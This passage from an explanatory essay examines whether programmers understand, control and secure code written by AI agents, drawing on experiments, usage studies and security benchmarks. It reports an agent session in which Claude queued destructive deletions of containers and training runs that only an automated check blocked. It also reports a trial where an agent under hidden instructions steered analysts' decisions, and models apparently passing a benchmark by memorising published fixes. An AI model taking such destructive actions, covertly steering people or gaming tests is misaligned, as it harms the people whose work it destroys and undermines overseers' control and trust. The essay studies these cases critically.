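| Oertel and colleagues | 35 | Errors in a short program of their own | 80% | 88.5%, no AI |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 | Their own website | 67% | 84%, restricted chatbot |
| Alakmeh and colleagues | 21 | Relevant parts of a system they had changed | 59% | 62%, no AI |
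| Qiao and colleagues | 15 | An existing application they had added to | 48% | 52%, no AI |

The percentages come from different tests, so they are mainly useful for comparisons within each row. All four differences are in the same direction, but those in the last two rows are small enough that they could be due to chance.

Much of the contrast is probably due to what the tests covered. In the upper two rows, participants answered questions about a program they had just produced, and those who wrote it by hand had made most of its choices. In the lower two, other people had already written most of the system. A student who added 80 lines to an application of nearly 4,000 had made hardly any of its choices, with or without Copilot. Premise 4 therefore gives little reason to expect a large gap in these studies, so they are weak evidence against it.

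These results are relevant to a common kind of work, since programmers spend much of their time on systems that others wrote. Copilot did not free participants to learn how the whole application worked, though one might have hoped it would. Participants always used Copilot second, when they already knew the application, which should have raised their scores if anything. But they had also been working for about an hour, and tiredness may have lowered their scores. With 15 participants, the study could also easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

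One participant passed all 13 tests with Copilot but got only about a third of the comprehension points, and described the work as copying and pasting the first solution. Before language models, a teacher or manager could take working code as a fair sign that its author understood it, but that sign is now much less useful. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students who did better on the background quiz also produced better first versions when they had only the chatbot. With the agent, weak and strong students produced equally good first versions and differed only in how well they answered the questions.

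### What people pick up and what they could find out

These experiments measured how much people happened to understand when they finished a task. They are less informative about Premise 4, which concerns whether people can understand a program at all without making its choices. A programmer who saves ten minutes by using a chatbot could spend them reading the code, but Oertel and colleagues found no sign that their participants did so. In screen recordings, participants ran the program and its tests about as often in both conditions. Ten people said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done".

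They had no particular reason to do more, because nobody had warned them about the test. Oertel and colleagues cite research by Grinschgl and others in which people who handed memory work to an external aid did worse on a surprise memory test. The loss almost disappeared when people knew the test was coming, even though they still had to use the aid. None of the four experiments here compared people who expected questions with people who did not, so they don't show whether the same holds for code. But the memory research is a plausible reason to read their results as describing what people do by default.

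The default still matters a great deal, because the hospital engineer had no warning either.

People seem to know when they have understood less. Oertel and colleagues asked 33 participants to rate their understanding before the error search. Twelve gave their own code a higher rating, three gave the generated code a higher rating, and 18 rated both the same. Higher ratings were associated with faster searches. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, agent users also reported understanding their programs less well than chatbot users did. Yet even the chatbot group preferred the agent for future tasks, rating it 3.9 out of 5 and the chatbot 2.7. One student asked what the point was of "learning all this when the AI can build it out for you".

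### Reports from longer projects

Each of the four experiments fitted into an afternoon. Researchers would have to follow professionals working on a large program for months to see whether a small gap in understanding closes, stays the same or grows. For now, much of what people say about longer periods comes from practitioners' accounts, such as those in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues.

According to those accounts, engineers avoid parts of the system they no longer trust, small changes cause failures elsewhere, and the time saved on writing code goes into reviewing it. One source says a fix that used to take ten minutes becomes "a four-hour forensic investigation". Others report that newcomers learn the system more slowly because their colleagues can't explain it, and that the hardest work falls to the few people who still can.

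One would expect this if the gaps in the experiments accumulated. However, 58 of the 76 sources are articles by individual practitioners, and 11 come from companies or vendors, some of which may be selling a remedy. Many of the writers were responding to Storey, who co-wrote the review. People with a striking story or a strong opinion about AI are also more likely to write an article than people whose projects changed little.

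Even an accurate account in a blog post usually can't show how the same team would have done without an agent. Some practitioners suggest tracking figures that many companies already collect, such as how long it takes to recover from a failure or how often a change causes one. A rise in these figures could indicate a problem, but it could have many causes. One source concedes that such figures don't measure human understanding directly.

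*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, most of them software engineers, and 93.1% agreed that AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterwards. The respondents were not a random sample, and the question was whether this had ever happened to them, not how often. Someone who uses these tools every day has probably had the experience at least once.

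### Habits that go with understanding

People with the same tool differed a great deal in how much they understood. Several of the researchers looked for habits that might explain this, and their results mostly fit common sense. Among the agent users in the zic-zac-zoe experiment, those who accepted changes one file at a time scored highest on comprehension:

| What students did with the agent's edits | Comprehension | Background quiz | Students |
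|---|---|---|---|
| Let them through by sending the next prompt | 61.5% | 60.3% | 6 |
| Rejected or rewrote them | 66.1% | 68.2% | 15 |
| Accepted all at once | 66.4% | 66.9% | 20 |
| Accepted them file by file | 77.7% | 71.4% | 7 |

Many students did more than one of these things, so the last column adds up to more than the 27 who had the agent. The table can't show what caused the differences in understanding, because the students who reviewed each file also knew more about web programming before they started (see the background column) and might have understood their programs better anyway. Balepur and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for background, but the adjustment can't be precise with so few students. Even the most careful group scored below the chatbot group's average of about 84%.

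The way students wrote their prompts raises the same difficulty. Nearly all the agent users copied the task description into a prompt at some point, and they averaged 65.4% on comprehension. Those who translated requirements into technical instructions averaged 74.3%. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code had the lowest average, 63.5%. They were probably already lost when they asked, so their low average is not good evidence that explanations reduce understanding.

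Qiao and colleagues divided their participants into two halves by comprehension score and watched recordings of them working with Copilot. The halves differed most sharply in what they did after adding code. The higher-scoring half went back to look at the code after writing or inserting some of it 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the lower-scoring half. The lower-scoring half spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 8% for the higher-scoring half. Rereading code within the program may well help people see how it fits together, but people who already understand the application also know where to look, so their understanding could just as easily have led to the rereading.

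Alakmeh and colleagues sorted their participants into three types. Three "self-sufficient" developers could do the whole task themselves. Ten "understanding-gated" ones understood the system and made a plan, but had trouble carrying it out without AI. Eight "AI-steered" ones depended on AI even to understand the system and make a plan, and they scored 36% on comprehension, about half the others' score. This is weaker evidence about reliance on AI than it appears, because the researchers used the comprehension results, including the sketches, to assign the types, so a difference in comprehension was partly built in. Three of the eight "AI-steered" students had also been in the group without ChatGPT, so using AI during the task can't explain their low scores.

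In the planted-error experiment, people searched more slowly if more of their final program came from the chatbot, and also if they had copied more of the task description into their prompts. People who did both had the worst results. Restating the task in their own words might have made them notice what it required, and copying the description let them skip that step. However, Oertel and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and people who found a task dull or difficult may have both copied more and paid less attention to the result.

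Seven of their interviewees said they now ask for smaller pieces of code. Practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues give similar advice, such as never generating more code than one can review in a sitting. Others suggest sketching a solution before asking the model, or having two colleagues retype a complicated piece of generated code together while they discuss it. Some have set up an agent that quizzes them about a change and blocks the change until they can explain it. All of these practices make a person work through the code again, which is a good reason to expect them to help, but the review collects recommendations and doesn't include trials of them.

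The zic-zac-zoe experiment is the closest thing to a trial of small pieces. The researchers assigned students to the agent or the chatbot at random, so the chatbot users did not score higher because they were more careful to begin with. Something about receiving five generic lines at a time and having to fit them into a program helped them understand it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the pieces' size from that of adapting them, or from that of the chatbot's refusal to do more. To separate these effects, researchers would have to assign habits at random, for instance by making some agent users approve every file and letting others accept everything at once. They would also need a detailed record of what people did. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes a way to do this by linking prompts and screen recordings to people's explanations afterwards, and scoring their understanding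 of the process separately from their understanding of the solution.

Latif and colleagues watched 14 developers each spend up to an hour building a small web application with their own choice of tools. Partway through, the researchers asked them to explain, fix or change a part of it. Those who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file, while three others could not find it. Seniority made no visible difference. But two developers who had typed almost nothing were as quick as those who had written their code by hand, for a reason not examined in the experiments. Their teams had written shared instructions that made the agent arrange every program in the same familiar way, so the developers knew where things would be before the agent had written them.

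Two people are only an illustration, and finding the right file is the easy part of understanding a program. Still, their case fits premise 4 better than it first appears to, because although they had not written the code, they or their colleagues had made many of the choices about its structure in advance, for all their programs. If the hospital had had a similar rule, such as one place in every program for handling incoming payment notices, the engineer would have known which of the nine files to open. She would still have had to notice that nobody had decided what to do with a correction.

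## Who makes the decisions when a model writes the code

Premise 5 is that a person who does not understand a program cannot control its complexity, security or performance. "Control" covers at least four powers: choosing what to build, choosing how to build it, noticing and stopping a mistake before it does harm, and changing or replacing the result later.

The hospital engineer chose what to build, though she never considered corrections, and the agent chose how to build it. She could have held the feature back before it shipped, but she saw no reason to, and the double claims continued for a month. Even then she could switch the feature off, repair it or have an agent rewrite it. She had kept some of these powers and lost others, so it matters which of them depend on understanding.

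### A new wing and a busy reviewer

Suppose the hospital also wants a new wing, and its director knows nothing about structural engineering. She decides how many beds it will have and where the wards go. She can reject the drawings, stop the work, or have the wing rebuilt or pulled down twenty years later. Most people would still say she controls the building, even though she doesn't choose the thickness of the beams and couldn't tell a sound beam from a weak one.

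The director doesn't need to understand the building's structure because other people do. A structural engineer calculates the loads, an inspector checks them, and both answer for their work. She also needs them for decisions that seem to be hers alone. She may ask for a wider corridor without knowing that the wall in the way holds up the floor above. So premise 5 is wrong about each person separately, but somebody still has to judge what the director can't, or some check has to do it equally well. For the nine files at the hospital, nobody filled the engineer's role, and the only check was a set of tests that the agent itself had written.

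A person can also fully understand a flaw and be unable to stop it from doing harm. Imagine that a colleague reads the nine files an hour before the release and sees that a second notice will trigger a second claim. A repair would take a day, she has forty other changes to read, and the only manager who can postpone the release is on a plane. The release goes ahead with the flaw, and the second insurer still overpays.

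| | Choose what to build | Choose how | Notice and stop a mistake | Change it later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director of the hospital | Yes | Hardly at all | Through engineers and inspectors | Yes, at a price |
| Reviewer without time | No | No | Notices it but can't stop it | Perhaps |
| Hospital engineer | Mostly | No | Not for a month | Yes |

Reviewers seem likely to run short of time more often as agents do more work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their work week to read everything their agents produced, so people built tools to monitor the agents instead. InfoQ reports that one change proposed on the team that makes Claude Code went through more than fifty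 rounds of review in a night, most of them presumably while the people on the team were asleep.

### What users decide and what the agent decides

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) has the largest body of evidence on who decides what. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A little over half of the sessions were for writing, fixing or testing code, and the rest were for other tasks such as running software, planning changes and analysing data.

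Anthropic had a language model read each transcript and list the meaningful decisions in it. The model sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

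A typical session had about four turns, each made up of a user's prompt and the work that followed. On average, one prompt led to about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and 2,400 words of output. Claude took about eight actions per turn when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

Defenders of delegation can fairly cite this as support. Users mostly chose what to build and let Claude choose how, as one would expect if they delegated only the work Brooks called accidental. But Claude also made about 30% of the planning decisions, which include deciding when the work is finished.

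The percentages also make the line between planning and execution look clearer than it is. In the hospital's session, the request to bill the second insurer would count as a planning decision by the engineer. Nobody raised the question of corrections, so the model reading the transcript might not have listed any decision about them. If it had noticed the line of code that treats every notice as a new payment, it would probably have classified it as execution, since it was a choice about what code to write. Yet that line determined how much the second insurer paid. Some of the execution decisions that users leave to Claude must be like this one, and the study can't show how many.

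### Expertise and success

Anthropic also had a model rate each user's expertise at the task, rather than at their job, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating depended on how precisely the user gave directions, what she asked Claude to verify, and which of the two tended to correct the other. For example, a senior engineer asking her first question about Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she states exactly which rules a script must enforce and catches the month-end case that the script gets wrong.

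The strictest measure of success was "verified success". A model had to judge that the user had achieved her aim, and the transcript had to contain at least one piece of concrete evidence, such as passing tests or work saved to the project's history.

| | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
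| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up without any code after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

These figures adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software. Most of the gain came between the novice and intermediate levels. Experts also got more work out of each prompt, about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices. So people who knew their task well handed over more at a time, and their sessions still succeeded more often.

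The rating only partly supports the conclusion that domain knowledge gives people control even when they don't write the code. The expertise and success scores came from the same transcript, so a smooth session may have made its user look more expert. Anthropic's sample request from an "expert" also showed deep knowledge of the code and its technical environment, so some of the experts were presumably good programmers, and their advantage may have come from their programming skill.

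The results by occupation are a better test because they don't depend on how well the user performed in the session. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. They reached at least partial success 89% of the time, compared with 88% for everyone else. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers did slightly better than the software group. This may be because managers are good at directing others, but Anthropic points out that they may also be more likely to say when they got what they asked for, which would count as evidence of success.

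Programmers may well attempt harder tasks than lawyers or accountants do, and if so, the small gap understates the difference in ability. A model also had to infer each user's occupation from clues such as file names and vocabulary, and could do so in only about 70% of sessions.

Other weaknesses affect the whole study. Models classified the transcripts, which are often too long and complex for people to check the labels reliably. Anthropic was studying its own product, and it left out automated use with no person in the conversation. Most seriously, it did not observe what happened to the code afterwards. The hospital engineer's session would have counted as a verified success, since she got the feature she asked for and the tests passed. For the same reason, an encouraging fall in the share of sessions spent fixing broken code, from 33% to 19%, could mean that Claude broke less code or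 that people noticed less of what it broke.

### Decisions that people think are their own

A transcript can show that a user chose an option without showing where her preference came from. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* and summarised in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to judge whether an advisory programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended either extending the programme to every farm or ending it.

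Each analyst faced four choices, each between two defensible options. One choice, as Turner explains in *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), was whether to measure productivity by yield per hectare or yield per dollar spent. The analysts didn't know that a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option and, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), to switch if the data clearly contradicted it.

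The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. They would have done so half the time if the agent had had no influence, so the effect is easier to see by supposing that they followed the agent in some share f of the decisions and ignored it in the rest, where they agreed with it half the time by luck:

f + (1 − f)/2 = 0.86, so f = 0.72

On this simple picture, the coin flip determined 72% of the decisions and the analysts determined 28%. Having an opinion beforehand only partly protected analysts from the agent's influence. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent opposed them than when it agreed.

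The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect (17 points), which could be due to chance. But the earlier choices had already strongly influenced the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans on those choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. More than half of the analysts still rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

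None of the analysts made a mistake by agreeing, since both options were defensible, and people adopt a colleague's good argument without losing control of their work. The analysts may have done better overall with the agent. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 6% of the analyses done with it had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without AI, and that the median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes. But the trial was small, and KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

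Still, the trial casts doubt on the 70% figure. If the hospital's agent had proposed treating every notice as a separate payment and given a plausible reason, the engineer might well have agreed, and a reader of the transcript could then have credited her with the decision. The trial concerned statistics and used an agent told to persuade, so nobody can calculate from it how many of the users' planning decisions were really theirs. In ordinary use, the agent's position also isn't assigned at random. It may lean the same way for thousands of users, so many teams could arrive at the same answer while each believes it decided independently.

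Turner's remedy is to have the agent set out such choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Before he puts his name on an analysis, he wants to be able to say why each choice suits his question and how a different choice would change the conclusion.

### How experienced developers supervise agents

Some developers also keep control of the execution decisions. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 developers work with agents between August and October 2025 and interviewed them afterwards. Each developer worked for 45 minutes on a task they chose. The researchers also surveyed 99 other developers. Everyone in the study had at least three years of professional experience, and the median was about ten.

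All 13 supervised the design, the code or both. Nine, all working in areas they knew, carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Two had plans of more than 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. The median across the group was 1.8 steps per prompt. Survey respondents said they had to modify the agent's code about half the time, and 50 of the 99 said they determined the program's overall structure.

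Their main reason was that they cared about qualities such as correctness and readability, and didn't trust an agent to provide them unprompted. They happily gave it repetitive work, simple fixes and tests. Fifteen respondents thought agents unsuitable for work on rules specific to a business, and two thought them suitable. The hospital's rules for claims are an example of such rules. Opinion was more divided on high-level plans, for which 23 thought agents unsuitable and 13 thought them suitable. No respondent said an agent could replace human decisions.

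Huang and colleagues conclude that professionals do not vibe code, but three of the developers they observed came close to it by Fowler's definition, which depends on whether people look at the code. The three were working on unfamiliar tasks and let the agent drive the implementation, without necessarily reading its code. Two still refused to let it install some packages, and another used a debugger, a tool for following a program step by step, to find out why its code wasn't working properly. They had given up understanding the details and relied on general experience to tell when something was going wrong.

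The study is good evidence that experienced people can keep a lot of control over an agent, but weaker evidence about what most professionals do. Of the 4,141 people invited to take the survey, 249 responded. The researchers had found them through AI-related projects on GitHub, so most were probably AI enthusiasts. The 13 people observed were thinking aloud for a researcher, and they probably reviewed more than they would have unobserved. All of them used models that newer ones have since surpassed. Huang and colleagues expect people to need less line-by-line review as agents improve, but they think production software will still need human supervision.

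### Approving actions and interrupting them

Users can have a coding agent ask permission before each action or let it proceed without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

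Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. A newcomer checks each step in advance and so rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work, watches, and steps in when something looks wrong. In *Agentic coding*, a typical session had four turns. With an interruption in 9% of turns, spread evenly, a person would step in during about three sessions in ten:

1 − 0.91⁴ ≈ 0.31

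At the newcomers' rate of 5%, it would be fewer than two in ten.

That is a plausible way to stay able to stop mistakes without approving everything, but other explanations are possible. Claude Code's default setting at the time was to ask for approval, and some people may have taken a while to change it. Those who reached 750 sessions must have liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have trusted it more from the start. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more intervention regardless of the user's experience.

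Not every interruption catches a mistake. In a sample of 500,000, people most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% interrupted because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and others did so because they already had what they needed. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they step in with context or a correction in roughly 3% of turns. The study didn't measure how many mistakes they let through, so we don't know whether that is often enough.

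Claude can also stop to ask. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In about a third of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. Such questions may alert the user to a gap in the request, but only if the model has detected it. The hospital's agent worked for twenty minutes without asking anything. A question may also be slanted toward one answer, like those in the trial with the farming cooperative.

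People seem to look harder at plans than at single actions when asked to approve them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, but only 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. This makes sense if a plan is the easiest place to see that the agent has misunderstood the request. At the hospital, a plan that included the line "treat each payment notice as a new payment" would have given the engineer a much better chance of noticing the problem than a hundred requests to edit files.

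The effort of noticing mistakes also slows people down. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Qianou Ma and colleagues (2026) report on 20 professionals who used the same agent for a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more work to the agent completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often divided the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, so they finished less of the test.

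This seems to conflict with the session study, in which experts got more work out of each prompt. Both can be right, because a person can hand over a lot of work with one precise instruction and still examine the result closely. The participants also chose how much to delegate, so those who delegated most may have been those who would have struggled anyway. With only 20 people, it is hard to tell whether delegating caused their difficulties.

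Watching an agent and interrupting it works only if there is time between the start of a mistake and the harm. A badly designed feature may take the agent twenty minutes to write and can then wait for review, but a deletion takes a second. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop programs in about 2,000 containers, the separate compartments in which programs run on shared machines. It also queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs in progress on hundreds of processors. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran, so nobody lost any work. A person ready to interrupt would have had to be looking at the right moment, and being able to repair the program afterwards would not have brought the runs back.

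### Depending on the supplier

The hospital engineer still had the nine files, and in that sense could change or replace her program whenever she liked. But if she could make changes only through an agent, she also depended on the company that supplied it, which might raise the price, withdraw the model or alter how it behaved.

This loss of control is separate from the one in premise 5 because it doesn't depend on how well she understands the code. She could understand every line and still need five times as long for next month's work without the agent, while a team that understands none of its code may be able to switch to a rival's agent in a day. Programmers depend on compilers too, but many compilers are free and run on the programmer's own machine, where she can keep using an old version for as long as she wants.

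A supplier can change who supervises the agent. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user before it acted. On August 7, Anthropic announced that new sessions on most of its individual and team plans would start in "auto mode" from August 14. In this mode, an automated check reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

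Anthropic gave a week's notice, left existing choices in place, and lets users switch back with a keystroke. It also had reason to expect an improvement, since people had been approving 97% of the requests they saw. So the change was mild, and perhaps welcome to most users. Still, the company made a decision about supervision for everyone who had never touched the setting, and some of them may have thought that asking permission was just how the tool worked.

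Smaller changes are frequent. Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* lists 61 new versions between mid-July and September 18, 2026, about one a day. With the last of these, Claude Code began to read AGENTS.md, a file many teams write for other companies' agents, in projects without the instruction file it normally looks for. A team with only AGENTS.md could therefore make the same request on two successive days and have the agent follow different guidance, even though nobody on the team had changed anything. They could turn this off if they knew about it.

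Teams can reduce this dependence in at least two ways, neither of which requires anyone to understand the code. If they keep their specifications and tests in a form that any agent can use, another supplier's agent can take over, and the tests will show at least some of what it does differently. They can also run a model on their own machines, where no supplier can withdraw it or change its price.

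Understanding matters again if those measures fail. A programmer who knows how the nine files work can slowly carry on by hand while she looks for another agent. The hospital engineer would have to learn how her own program works before she could do the same, while the second insurer waited for its money back.

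## Whether programmers still master security

Suppose the hospital engineer next asks her agent for a web page where patients can see their invoices. When Ann opens her invoice, the page correctly shows her treatments, the payments from both insurers and the amount still to pay. The page does everything the engineer asked for, but it also shows Ann's invoice to anyone else who requests it, because the code doesn't check who is making the request.

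Security is the hardest of the three quality constraints in premise 5 for defenders of delegation. Unlike most requirements, which describe something a program should do, a security requirement forbids things, and the list of things to forbid has no natural end. If the hospital has 10,000 patients with one invoice each, there are 10,000 right pairings of patient and invoice and nearly 100 million wrong ones (10,000 × 9,999). The rule "patients see only their own invoices" covers all the wrong pairings on this page, but Ann's invoice might also reach a stranger through a search box, a reminder email or an error log.

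People who request a feature rarely mention any of this, and ordinary tests don't catch the omission. A test that logs in as Ann and opens her invoice will pass whether or not the check exists. To reveal the flaw, a test would have to log in as Bob, request Ann's invoice and confirm that the request is refused, and anyone who thinks of that test has already thought of the requirement.

*Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) gives a less obvious example from the compiler for the Vyper language. When a program replaces a list, it has to copy the contents before it records the new length. If it records the length first, a later safety check uses the wrong length and lets the program write outside the list. Every functional test in the project passes with either order.

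### Experiments with an AI assistant

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, ran an early experiment that people still cite. They gave 47 people, mostly students, up to two hours for a set of short programming tasks with security pitfalls. Of these, 33 could use an assistant built on Codex (an early OpenAI model, not today's agent of the same name) and 14 could not. Everyone could search the web. The researchers analysed five of the tasks:

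| Task | Secure solutions with the assistant | Secure solutions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number, in C | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks. But 21% of the smaller group is only three people, and when the researchers pooled the tasks and accounted for people's backgrounds, the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

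The finding on confidence is more worrying for delegation. On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Within the assistant group, the insecure answers tended to come from those who trusted it most. On the folder task, average trust in the assistant was 4.0 among people with insecure solutions and 1.5 among those with secure ones. A programmer who knows she is weak on security can ask somebody to check her work, but she has no reason to ask if she thinks it is already safe.

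Most other experiments have not found that assistants make code less secure. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 people, recruited through a freelancing site, build a small web application with user accounts. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third used the paid version. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security and scored each working program out of five, with one point for each common flaw it avoided. Working programs averaged 1.81 points without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. These differences could be due to chance, but they are in the opposite direction to Perry's.

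Jost and colleagues also summarise two smaller experiments with C programs. In one, by Sandoval and others, students with an assistant produced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than students without one. In the other, by Asare and others, people with GitHub Copilot wrote more secure code than people without it on the harder problem and about equally secure code on the easier one.

The Gemini experiment still gives critics of delegation some support. People with more years of programming wrote more secure programs, and several said they had checked Gemini's suggestions against what they already knew. But the effect of programming experience was modest, and people who reported security experience did no better than the rest.

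### Working code and secure code

All those participants used older assistants and decided what to copy. Benchmarks for current models do not involve a programmer. They test the same code twice, first for whether it works and then, with hidden tests, for whether it is secure.

*BaxBench* (2025) has 392 tasks, each of which is to write a small server program for a web application. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the strongest closed models of October 2026 produced code that was both correct and secure in 56% to 59% of attempts.

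*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws its SusVibes tasks from real projects, using 186 features that human programmers had first written with a security flaw and later repaired. It removes each feature and has an agent write it again from a description of what it should do. One task was to rebuild a function that checks passwords. The agent's version gave the right answers, but its response time varied in a way that could reveal which usernames existed. Few people who ask for a password check would think to specify its response time.

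*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer benchmark of 450 tasks in seven languages, built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The task descriptions never mention security.

| Benchmark and model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet (2025) | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| SusVibes, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
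| SusVibes, Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark, Claude Fable 5 (2026) | about 90% | 25.1% | about 28% |

The two 2026 results on SusVibes come from Endor Labs, a company that sells protection against such security flaws. It told the agents to follow good security practice, which is a stronger hint than most users give. It also left out tasks whose tests were unreasonably strict, so its scores aren't exactly comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues. Some models had apparently memorised the published repairs. Compagna (2026) explains in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* that the company doesn't count passes obtained this way, and that it confirmed 17 of them for Fable 5.1. He reports none for Astra in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*.

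Even so, the share of working code on SusVibes that is also secure has about doubled. The gap between the share of solutions that work and the share that work and are secure grew from 45 percentage points for Claude 4 Sonnet to 50 for Fable 5.1, because the code also works more often.

These percentages show that where a security mistake is possible, passing the functional tests is poor evidence that the agent avoided it. They don't show that more than half of what agents write is insecure, because researchers chose tasks in which somebody had already made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured the hard ones.

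Wu and colleagues also sorted the results by type of flaw. Agents wrote working code without the flaw most often (34% of attempts) when the danger was a program reading or writing the wrong part of its memory. Careful programmers prevent that with checks in the code they are writing anyway. The rate was 18% when the program had to control who may do what. When it had to withhold information, agents succeeded in one attempt out of 144. As with the invoice page, the specification didn't say which information to withhold, and the agents had little else to infer it from.

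Reminding the agent about security helps with some of this. Adding one sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities raised the share of tasks with working and secure code from about 25% to 46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two other models gained 16 or 17 percentage points, and a fourth gained one. In the SusVibes experiments of 2025, Claude 4 Sonnet gained only about three points when it was given the exact type of flaw to avoid, so newer models seem to make better use of a hint. But the reminder barely improved the results on withholding information, because it doesn't give the model the rules on who may see what.

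An agent may copy the security practices, good or bad, of the code around it. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), every agent wrote less secure additions to C and C++ projects when the neighbouring code was insecure. If the hospital's older pages never check who is making a request, an agent may well omit that check from the new invoice page.

### Flaws in software that people use

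*Vibe Security Radar*, a project at Georgia Tech's security lab SSLab, tries to count how many such flaws reach the public, which benchmarks can't show. For May 1, 2025 to March 24, 2026, it lists 78 published vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced, 43 of them of high or critical severity.

The lab finds the change that fixed a vulnerability, then uses the project's version history to find the earlier change that introduced the faulty lines. It searches that earlier change for traces of any of 40 AI tools, such as a line naming Claude Code as co-author. It then uses a language model to assess whether the change caused the vulnerability.

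This method misses many cases because some tools leave no mark, much software is closed, and the lab could trace a fix for only 24% of the 46,831 security notices it scanned. The model that does the judging also makes mistakes, so a few of the 78 may be wrong, but the true number is probably much higher.

The 78 cases are about 0.7% of the roughly 11,200 notices with a traceable fix. That is a small share given how much code models now write, but flaws often take years to surface, and most of the code in use is older than these tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March. Wider use of the tools could explain this rise even if their code was getting safer, so the count can't show whether models write worse code than people do.

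Several of the listed flaws resemble the one in the invoice page. One program let people without an account make themselves administrators. Another identified authorised users by their display names, which users can change.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that attracted a lot of attention in January 2026, had the same kind of flaw across its whole site. Its founder had announced that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. According to *Hacking Moltbook*, researchers at the security company Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a database key in the code that the site sends to every browser. This type of key is safe to publish if the owner has set rules on which records each visitor may read or change, but Moltbook had no such rules. Anyone with the key could read 1.5 million agent login tokens, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private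 messages, and could also edit posts.

Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on January 31, and Moltbook's team made the last repair at 01:00, a little over three hours later. The repairs took several rounds because, after the team had protected the most sensitive tables, Wiz's researchers found that they could still edit posts, and then found more exposed tables. So the team could change the program quickly even though nobody had written it by hand, but before Wiz contacted them they had no sign that anything was wrong.

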